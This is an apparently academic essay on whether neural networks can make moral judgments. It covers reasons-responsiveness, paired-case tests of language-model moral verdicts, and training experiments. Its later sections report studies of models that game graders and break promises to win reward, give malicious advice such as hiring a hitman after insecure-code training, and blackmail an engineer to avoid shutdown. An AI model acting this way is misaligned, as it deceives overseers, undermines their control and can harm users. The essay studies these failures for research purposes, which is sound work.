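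The octopus example shows that we can judge an act without knowing what its victim's pain is like, but not that a being that had never felt anything could know what is bad about pain. Such a being might have to take this on trust, as a blind person must take it on trust that ripe tomatoes and blood look alike. But a blind juror can decide whether a driver went through a red light, and understand why it matters, without ever having seen red. Similarly, a network without feelings might understand suffering less fully than people do and still judge whether someone was wrong to cause it. Cruelty is wrong because its victim can suffer, and a further argument is needed to show that the judge must be able to suffer too.

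Véliz has a stronger case about action. She thinks imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause is what motivates us to act well, and perhaps a being without feelings would not care enough to do so. Semler replies that such a being could desire other people's welfare without feeling anything. Their dispute does not settle whether it could make moral judgments, because people can judge correctly without caring.

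### Commitment and levels of description

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible for their outputs and should not be credited with moral judgment. Keshet holds that responsible agents make commitments. Someone who promises to help a friend understands that she has bound herself, can tell whether she has kept her word, and can be called to account if she has not. This requires states that mean something to the agent herself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake.

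A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and selects one, often partly at random. Keshet is right that random selection is not choosing, but this does little to settle whether a model could qualify, because a model can run without randomness by always selecting the most probable piece. The important claim is that nothing in the model means anything to the model. Keshet supports it mainly by arguing that training rewards the model for predicting text, not for understanding it.

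In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) replies that this confuses what a network is trained to do with how it does it. If the most efficient way to predict text about the world is to build an internal model of the world, training may produce one. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet people can think about prime numbers. Sekatskaya relies on functionalism, which identifies mental states by their causal roles. Keshet answers that the right causal organisation would not make a system's states meaningful to the system, and that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words refer to. Models that also process images have some contact, but Keshet cites studies in which their output still depended mainly on text. These findings might not hold for later models.

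Keshet also says that statistical correlations, and therefore not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, explains why this does not follow. We can describe a committee member as a collection of cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and we can also say that she raised her hand because she intended to vote yes. Both descriptions can be true, and for many purposes the second explains more. List counts a system as an agent if we can best explain it as pursuing goals, choosing between options and acting because of its goals and representations.

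This standard excludes a thermostat, because a mechanical explanation of its behavior is simpler than saying it "wants" the room to be warmer, and just as good. List draws the same conclusion about a chess computer. Whether language models qualify depends partly on empirical facts. A model that gives inconsistent answers when the same question is reworded may have no stable beliefs. However, representing the world accurately would help a model with many tasks, so training might produce something like beliefs.

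List argues that a successful explanation can be evidence of agency without being what makes something an agent, so a machine's agency need not depend on which explanations people find useful. Even if a network is an agent, it might not make moral judgments. List says that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral cognition, which other animals arguably lack although they are agents.

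Keshet's best example is a model that tells one user that people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them in another context, and cannot reconcile the two answers. If a model does this, it is hard to say which answer is its judgment. But many of the people in the Swedish park also argued against opinions they had just given. The important question is how the model responds when someone points out the conflict. It might explain that the promises differed, withdraw one answer, or agree with whatever the user said last, and we cannot tell which from the way it selects text.

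### Fischer and Ravizza's conditions applied to networks

Keshet and Sekatskaya both appeal to Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsiveness to reasons but reach opposite conclusions. Keshet says that language models fail the test because they do not recognise reasons as reasons. Sekatskaya thinks that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. Developers want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel, and the model has to work out how much of the truth to tell. Sekatskaya requires only weak responsiveness, which a model has if it would respond suitably in at least one other possible case.

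Reactivity excludes very little, because almost any system whose output varies will sometimes change its output when there is good reason to. Network B answers "stop" for the bleeding cyclist and would answer "drive on" if he were unhurt and the description did not mention blood. Strictly, B still fails, because it responds to the missing word and not to the missing injury. But a network that responded to real need in one kind of emergency and guessed in all the others would pass. The test must therefore rely mostly on receptivity to rule systems out.

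People sometimes see what they ought to do and don't do it, which lets us distinguish recognizing a reason from acting on it. If a network outputs only "stop" or "drive on", an observer can't make this distinction, because a wrong answer could mean either that the network missed the reason or that it registered the reason but the answer did not reflect it. A language model can provide more evidence, since it may write that a stranger is badly hurt and then recommend driving on, but its text may not be a reliable record of how it reached the verdict.

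Both conditions apply to a mechanism, so we need to know what counts as the mechanism in a network. In one way this is easier than with people. Nobody can repeat the evening on which Thomas failed to go to the airport, but an experimenter can run the same weights again on a slightly different case. However, the whole set of weights may be too broad to count as the mechanism. Network C contains one process that responds to need and another that responds to the word "blood". If the mechanism is the entire network, C is responsive to need even when its answer came only from the process that responds to "blood".

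A language model makes this problem worse, because the same weights can produce the replies of a conscientious judge or a swindler, depending on its instructions. If we hold only the weights fixed, a model playing a swindler will count as receptive because it could have played the judge. We should therefore hold the standing instructions fixed as well. This fits a proposal, which Sekatskaya adopts from other philosophers, that the best candidate for a subject is the model as it runs in a single conversation, rather than the hardware or the weights. But we can't hold everything fixed, because with the same weights, the same text and no randomness, only one answer is possible, and nothing would count as responsive to reasons.

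Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. A language model can write that it accepts responsibility, but we have seen that such statements are weak evidence. Its initial training is more like an upbringing than like the operation on Mary, whose surgeon implanted new preferences, because Mary already had opinions to replace and a network with random weights has none. Retraining a finished model to reverse its verdicts on abortion would be closer to surgery. Sekatskaya holds that an artificial agent's changes are free only if its own higher-order goals drive them and they fit its stable character. She expects future systems to meet this condition.

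Whether a network owns its mechanism matters to whether we can blame it but, as with Mary, probably not to whether it can make moral judgments. The same applies to much of what Keshet says about commitment, since someone can make moral judgments without being a fair target for resentment. But she must be committed in a more modest sense. If she condemns one broken promise and excuses another like it, she has to find a relevant difference or change one of her verdicts.

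Finally, receptivity requires an understandable pattern of responses, and Fischer and Ravizza's imagined observer judges the pattern in light of the agent's own values. It is unclear whose values he should use for a network. Using the developers' values would test whether the network does what they want, while using his own would test whether it agrees with him. He could try to infer the network's values from its verdicts, but then almost any pattern would make sense. If a network stopped for a man with a broken leg, but not for one with a broken leg and a head wound, he could infer that it values helping people with fewer injuries.

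Fischer and Ravizza also want the pattern to be grounded in reality, which an observer can begin to check without first deciding what a network values or which moral theory is true. Some relations between cases hold on almost any moral view. If nothing else changes, a head wound does not reduce a man's need for help, and a promise is no less binding because the description mentions it last. People can agree on both points even if they disagree about whether an important promise outweighs a sprained ankle. The observer can therefore start by checking whether the network's verdicts are consistent with these relations.

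## Tests that change the reasons in a case and watch the verdict

Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity partly by how an agent would respond in other possible cases. With a neural network, an experimenter can produce many of these by editing the description of a case and running the network again. The verdict should change if the edit changes what the reasons support, and stay the same if the edit changes only something irrelevant. Researchers have tried this on dozens of language models, and the results depend a good deal on what they edited.

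### The injured stranger in pairs

In an invented example, an experimenter writes 100 descriptions of a driver who would have to break an ordinary promise to help a badly injured stranger. Nobody else is around, so the right verdict is always "stop". She makes two edited copies of each description. In one, paramedics are already treating the stranger, so the right verdict becomes "drive on". In the other, the stranger's smart coat becomes a shabby one, which should make no difference. A neural network changes its verdict in 84 of the 100 cases when she adds the paramedics and in 22 when she changes the coat.

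The gap between the two rates, here 62 percentage points, is more informative than either rate alone. It would be about zero for a network that answered by coin toss, which would change about 50 verdicts after either edit, and for one that always answered "stop", which would change none. The experimenter should also rerun the unedited descriptions, because a language model's output is often partly random. If 8 verdicts change when the text stays the same, the coat probably accounts for only about 14 of the 22 changes.

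Verdicts can also change in the wrong direction, as a fuller count shows:

| Verdict before and after the edit | Paramedics added | Coat changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, then drive on | 70 | 18 |
| Drive on, then stop | 14 | 4 |
| Stop both times | 12 | 64 |
| Drive on both times | 4 | 14 |

In the paramedics column, the network is right both before and after the change in only the first 70 pairs. In another 14, it would leave the stranger when he is alone and stop once he has help. Both answers are wrong, yet these pairs raise the rate of change from 70 to 84. The direction of change also matters for the coat. Random variation should produce about as many changes one way as the other, but 18 strangers lose the driver's help when their coat becomes shabby and only 4 gain it. This suggests that signs of poverty make the network less likely to answer "stop".

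When a reason comes in degrees, the order of the verdicts also matters. Suppose the stranger has a grazed knee, then a sprained ankle, then a broken leg, then a broken leg and a head wound. One network answers "drive on", "drive on", "stop", "stop", and another answers "drive on", "stop", "drive on", "stop". The second network has the same fault as Eric, who saw that $1,000 was too much for a ticket but not that $1,001 was. We would miss this fault if we compared only the mildest injury with the worst.

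Network B, which responds to the mention of blood, could pass a careless version of this test, because an edit that heals the stranger will usually remove the blood too. A good pair separates the injury from the mention of blood, for example by making it stage blood. Published pairs can have the same problem. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) includes a pair about lying to save innocent lives and lying to save one's public face, which a model could sort correctly by reacting to the word "innocent".

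A relevant edit may also leave the verdict unchanged. Adding a head wound to a broken leg strengthens the reason to stop, but the answer was already "stop". Experimenters can detect such effects by measuring the probability of each answer as well as recording which one the model gives.

### Three problems for any test

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a system that makes predictions without responding to the relevant reasons is not competent. He doesn't think current systems are competent, but says future ones might be.

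The first of three problems named in the roadmap by Haas and colleagues is that a model may give a good answer either by reasoning about the case or by reproducing patterns in its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the roadmap, calls this the facsimile problem. The training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to invent cases that are not in any model's training data, and they offer one about an unusual use of artificial insemination within a family.

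The second problem is that many considerations, moral and non-moral, bear on a case together. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues recommend building questions in which testers can swap many such details, some relevant and some not, which applies the paired-case method on a larger scale.

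The third problem is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so more than one answer may be acceptable. Freire and colleagues point out that one model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. Its verdict may then change between paired cases because the model has switched perspectives, even if it would assess the reasons sensibly from either one. Testers can reduce this risk by stating which standards apply.

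### Edits that are meant to matter

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, and on edited versions of them. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers edited the dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. Not every edit suited every dilemma.

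For each dilemma, Sauter and Schirmer estimated the probability that the model would choose to break the rule, and calculated how much it changed from the original version to the edited one. They averaged over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options, so that they would not mistake an effect of wording or order for an effect of the edit. Nearly every model became more likely to break the rule after each kind of edit, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

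They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted furthest when the victims were close to the agent (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). Most models shifted furthest when the benefits were explicit. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift in the same cases. With only 20 dilemmas, the comparisons for individual models are rough. They still show why agreement on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence of receptivity, since two judges can reach the same verdicts and differ about what would change their minds.

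It is less clear which shifts were *correct*. Sauter and Schirmer kept the physical consequences the same, so an edit that spelled out the benefits often added little that the model couldn't have worked out. A perfect judge might not have changed its verdict at all. A vivid description of screams may be evidence of worse suffering, or it may only be better writing. And philosophers disagree about whether we may break a rule for our family that we may not break for strangers. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, but we can't determine from the size of the shift whether they are less receptive to reasons or harder to sway with emphasis.

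### Edits that should change nothing

The largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe everyday conflicts and ask strangers who was to blame. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model edit the posts, and they also varied how they asked for the verdict.

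| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement in three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explained first and gave its verdict second | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a separate opening message | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict, only the story | 55.0% |

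van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had no more effect than random variation. But the first row counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, which gives it more chances to register a change than a single run of an edited post. GPT-4.1, the steadiest model, changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits and disagreed with itself on only 3.9% of posts. The small edits therefore probably did have some effect, though not a large one.

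The models' sensitivity to point of view is harder to assess. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the same central conflict, but a narrator who asks whether he was at fault has an interest in the answer, and a reader may reasonably allow for that. A version about "the main person" removes this reason for caution. When the models changed their verdicts, they tended to move from blaming one party to blaming both or neither, which might be sensible when the account no longer comes from one side.

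The persuasive remarks raise the same difficulty. When the narrator added that most people thought he had overreacted, the models blamed him more often, by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are some evidence that he did overreact. The models also blamed him slightly more when he added that he didn't think he had done anything wrong. In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for a cup of caffeinated tea, and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him after he added this denial. The models were clearly not just agreeing with the narrator, but his confidence is a weak reason to change the verdict.

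The changes of procedure provide the best evidence of a fault, because moving the instructions cannot change how much anyone is to blame. About 22% of verdicts changed anyway, well above random variation. The 55% in the last row is weaker evidence. A model that receives only a story may offer sympathy and advice instead of a judgment, and another model then had to classify its reply as one of the five verdicts. Human annotators who did the same task agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

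Verdicts were least stable when a model had first blamed both parties or neither. Many of these cases are close calls that sensible people would also waver on, so the instability is weaker evidence about how models judge clear cases. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the procedure changed.

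Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did find large effects in clear cases. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, they collected 60 short stories and pictures irrelevant to the dilemmas, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. Some questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, less likely to choose the right action by more than 30% on average.

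Pleasant and neutral stories also made that model less likely to choose well, so much of the drop came from adding any story. Neutral stories are therefore a better baseline than no story, and the average effect of unpleasant stories relative to that baseline was at most a little over 10%. For GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models tested, most effects on its judgments of other people's behaviour were too small to distinguish from chance. Letting a model reason first weakened the effect in easy cases but did not remove it, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

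The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the story stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who found that language models amplify cognitive biases in moral decisions. A model that leans towards answering "no", for example, may say "no" both when asked whether the driver should stop and when asked whether she should drive on. Together, those answers show only a preference for the word "no", not a verdict on the case. A preference for inaction causes a similar problem, because the driver can count as inactive either by staying in her car or by staying at the scene. Testers therefore need to ask each question both ways round.

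Early studies suggest that models' moral answers also vary with the language of the question. Translation can change the relevant reasons, because the nearest word for "promise" may imply a weaker obligation, and a question in another language may reasonably suggest that other customs apply. But a broken leg is an equally good reason to stop whether the question is in Hindi or English.

### Picking out what matters

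A short moral puzzle spares the judge much of the work of identifying what matters, because its writer has already left out irrelevant details such as the weather and chosen morally loaded words like "steal" and "betray". Someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to pick out the injury as important and ignore details like the day of the week without this help. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticize most evaluations for testing mainly whether models match human judgments.

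*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which six models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs without knowing who had written them. In the first experiment, which used 12 published puzzles, these assessors rated four of the six models better than the ordinary people at identifying relevant features. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.33 on a log-odds scale, meaning that assessors would prefer it to the human responses in about 58% of direct comparisons.

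The second experiment used 12 new stories with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time, no model beat the human responses at identifying what mattered, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 41% of comparisons, down from about 53%. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard puzzles make models seem more capable than they are.

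That may be right, but the stories in the second experiment were both new and noisy, so we can't tell whether the models had relied on the puzzles being familiar or on their being tidy. The experimenters also chose the best of several human responses for each story, which made the human responses harder to beat. And when the assessors judged which list of features was better, its style may have influenced them.

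In a later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise alone. They built 1,000 cases and presented each one with and without an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each version. A separate program converted the lists into numbers and scored how similar they were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1.

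The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but little else. Average similarity between the clean and noisy lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, sometimes scored about as low as unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure. This is good evidence that distractions affected the models of early 2026 less than the results from 2025 suggested.

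But it covers only half of the paired-case method. A model that answered every question with "harm, honesty and fairness" would score perfectly. Kilov and colleagues recognise this problem, calling stability necessary but not sufficient. The measure is also coarse, because a list could lose the one consideration that decides the case and still closely resemble the original. A natural next step would be to remove a relevant fact from each story and check that the matching item disappears from the list.

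Other researchers score the reasoning in a model's answer without changing the case. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers wrote scoring criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, models averaged 77.5% on criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but 41.5% on criteria about integrating competing considerations and justifying the trade-offs.

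In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute much of this poor result to the marking criteria. They asked models to write their own criteria, as the philosophers had. The criteria from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored around 70%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points.

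Rewriting the criteria raised scores by 18 points, which shows how much such scores depend on the marker. The argument that models reason well is less convincing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test barely separates good models from weak ones. A long enough list of considerations will include most of what matters in almost any dilemma. Moral judgment requires the driver to recognize that the promise and the injury both matter, and then to decide between them.

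### From written verdicts to conduct and new cases

In all these tests, the model receives a case and a moral question about it. An AI agent carrying out tasks may get no such question. Suppose a model is scheduling deliveries and reads, among forty routine messages, that a courier feels faint and has chest pain. It would have to notice the message and change the plan. A paired test could replace the chest pain with a flat tyre and compare the two schedules. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found gaps between the values models state and the values implicit in their actions, so good verdicts on written cases don't establish good conduct.

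How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that before deploying a system we need to know whether its behaviour reliably approximates that of a moral person, not whether it understands morality. Tests of conduct would answer that question directly. But if moral judgment requires treating considerations as reasons, paired cases show only that the network's verdicts track those considerations. To come closer to testing for moral judgment in this sense, the experimenter could explain to the network that it gives head wounds too little weight, then run new pairs to see whether its verdicts on head wounds improve while the others stay the same.

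More testing of the same kind helps only up to a point. If a network fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases reveal no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.3% and 1,000 cases, that chance is about 5%. A thousand correct verdicts are therefore good evidence that the network fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases, but only for cases like those in the test. If blood almost always accompanies need in those cases, network B will pass nearly every time.

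Cases are more useful when rival explanations predict different verdicts for them. A tester will learn more about network B from the bloodless stroke case than from another thousand cases of bleeding cyclists. But she can rule out only the wrong patterns she thinks of.

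## Training experiments: what a network learns from the same examples

Researchers who train a network have an advantage over those who test a finished one, because they choose the training examples. They can make two possible grounds for an answer coincide in every training case, as need and blood do for networks A and B, and then use cases where the two support different answers to see which one the network follows.

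### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known early case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results instead of showing it the right answers. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent had kept its skill at jumping over obstacles but used it for something its trainers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar fault in a program that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

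Chance can also affect what a network learns. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained several copies of the same image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on unusual ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera not represented in the training data. The researchers called this problem underspecification. A developer who trained a network on the injured-stranger cases twice might get network A the first time and network B the second, and an ordinary test would not reveal the difference.

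### One set of records, two motives

A network's earlier training can also determine how it generalises from its examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed this with language models that assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which shares out the work by favouring qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

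When the researchers tested the copies on cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The copies had learned different policies from the same examples because they had read different material beforehand. Trainers can therefore deliberately set part of a network's inductive bias.

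The effect was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The copy that had read about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time. This is less surprising given that "choose the cheapest crew" now fitted every example, whereas the charter fitted 98% of them. More troublingly, this copy still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so an examiner who only talked to it would have missed the change.

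### Pleasing the grader

Suppose an automatic grader rewards a model for honest answers. The model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call "reward-seeking". A reward-seeker is like Kant's merchant, who is honest when it is good for business. Trainers can rule out network B by adding bloodless strokes to its examples, but they cannot rule out a reward-seeker by adding more graded cases, because one that predicts the grader correctly gives the rewarded answer in all of them.

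Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones, while the other read the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies to write code and compared how often each used double quotation marks. If the first used them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both did what users wanted, the gap would be negative.

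The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another authority's. In early trials they described only one authority's preference, and the models inferred that the others would want the same thing. A model that cared only about users might then have changed its style because it took the grader's preference as evidence of what users wanted. The researchers also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect that this model's training had not fully worked.

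They then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. Over the run, the average gap in the grader's favour grew across 14 coding tests. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep a promise. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task.

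| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, though an observer who saw only the 9% would think it fairly trustworthy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to cheat on coding tests, and their results support this interpretation. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

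The evidence about how reward-seeking develops comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The experiment also only distinguishes pleasing the grader from pleasing someone else. A model that kept its word because OpenAI's leadership wanted it to would still be responding to the wrong consideration. The reason to keep the promise is that the supervisor is relying on it, whatever the grader or the leadership prefers. A model that responded to this reason would seldom break the promise in either condition, so both rates of promise-breaking would be low and the gap between them would be close to zero.

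### From insecure code to murder

Training can also change behavior that the examples never mention. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this spread "emergent misalignment" and found it in about 50% of answers from the more recent GPT-4.1.

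Graff expected networks to extend moral examples in ways people would find alien. This extension went far beyond the examples, but people commonly make the same kind of inference, that someone who secretly sabotages the work of people who ask for help probably can't be trusted with their marriages either. The spread also depended on the format of the answers, which would not matter to a malicious person. The model gave more malicious answers when the researchers asked for them in a format that resembled computer code.

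Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment with the same insecure code, but with users who asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. Training on these examples did not produce similar misconduct. The legitimate purpose removes the main reason against writing the code, because the user is no longer a victim. We would therefore expect this result if the network had registered that reason. Betley and colleagues instead propose that the assistant's apparent intention in the examples determines what the network generalizes from them. The assistant seems malicious when it gives faulty code to an unsuspecting user, but helpful when a teacher has requested it.

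### Instructions that account for bad behaviour

A technique called inoculation prompting can limit the spread without supplying a legitimate purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code with the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When they later removed the instruction, or replaced it with one to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models very rarely showed the broader misconduct.

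The instruction to be evil gives no good reason to write insecure code, and if anything it makes the behaviour worse, because the flaws are now deliberate sabotage. A likely explanation for its effect is that training changes weights only as far as needed to make the examples probable. If the instruction already makes insecure code more probable, less change is needed, and training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. The teacher's request could work in the same way. Both results would then show that a network is sensitive to whatever explains a behaviour, whether or not it justifies the behaviour.

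The inoculated models had still learned to misbehave. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even "You write secure code" had this effect. A person who understood why the original behaviour was wrong would not become malicious when told to write secure code. But the instruction resembles the setting of the training examples, so a learned association explains the result better than a reason does.

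### Does it help to explain why?

All these experiments trained models on examples of conduct or on claims about someone's preferences. Parents and teachers also explain *why* an action is right or wrong, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants them to have and gives reasons for much of what the company asks of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's experiments on whether such explanations improve conduct in new situations.

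The experiments used invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, which they removed before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

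A set of examples even less similar to the test, in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well with far less text. After training on conversations about, for example, how to settle a copyright dispute, the model was much less likely to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It also did better on a broader assessment of conduct than models trained on scenarios close to the test. This is the strongest evidence here that examples with explanations can generalise better than examples without them.

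But the two sets of training examples differed in more than whether they included reasons. The advice went through several drafts, and in the final step Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution as closely as possible. When the researchers left out only this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, although the drafts already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, made the assistant sound more like a consistently decent character, or both. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model on equally thoughtful-sounding replies whose reasons were irrelevant, which would have helped separate these explanations.

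OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, is a different way of teaching grounds for action. It trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply before answering. A later study by Apollo Research and OpenAI used such training to reduce covert misconduct. According to Højmark and colleagues, the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. That is a problem for any training on reasons that ends with a score, because a model can learn which reasons the grader rewards.

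Other attempts to teach good conduct through documents have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems making good choices, including why they rejected the alternative, and another copy on documents about systems making bad choices. The two copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, both copies behaved about equally well overall, and the copy trained on bad choices did better on one test.

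Anthropic's documents seem to have worked much better. Training on material about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The training that followed may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's models then had reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training and trained its models on mathematics, code and reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also combines documents about a model's values with conversations that demonstrate them. It reports that training on the conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations unlike those in training.

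Baines and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can apply a principle that its training documents describe but its later training examples don't require. In one experiment, the documents covered all seven clauses of a charter, but the later examples required only five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but much less than the later examples, which led to near-perfect use of the five clauses they required. The benefit of the documents shrank when they only described the two clauses, without worked examples.

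This is not quite a test of learning *why*, because the charter's clauses include arbitrary details, such as which crew goes first in a tie, that nobody could work out from the idea of sharing work fairly. A better test would teach the purpose of a rule and then present a case covered by that purpose but not by the rule's wording.

### Learning a reason or learning a character

The models may succeed because they learn why certain actions are right and apply those reasons to new cases. They may instead succeed because they learn something broader that goes with the right actions, such as the character, or "persona", of a thoughtful and decent assistant. In that case, training on insecure code would teach the persona of a villain.

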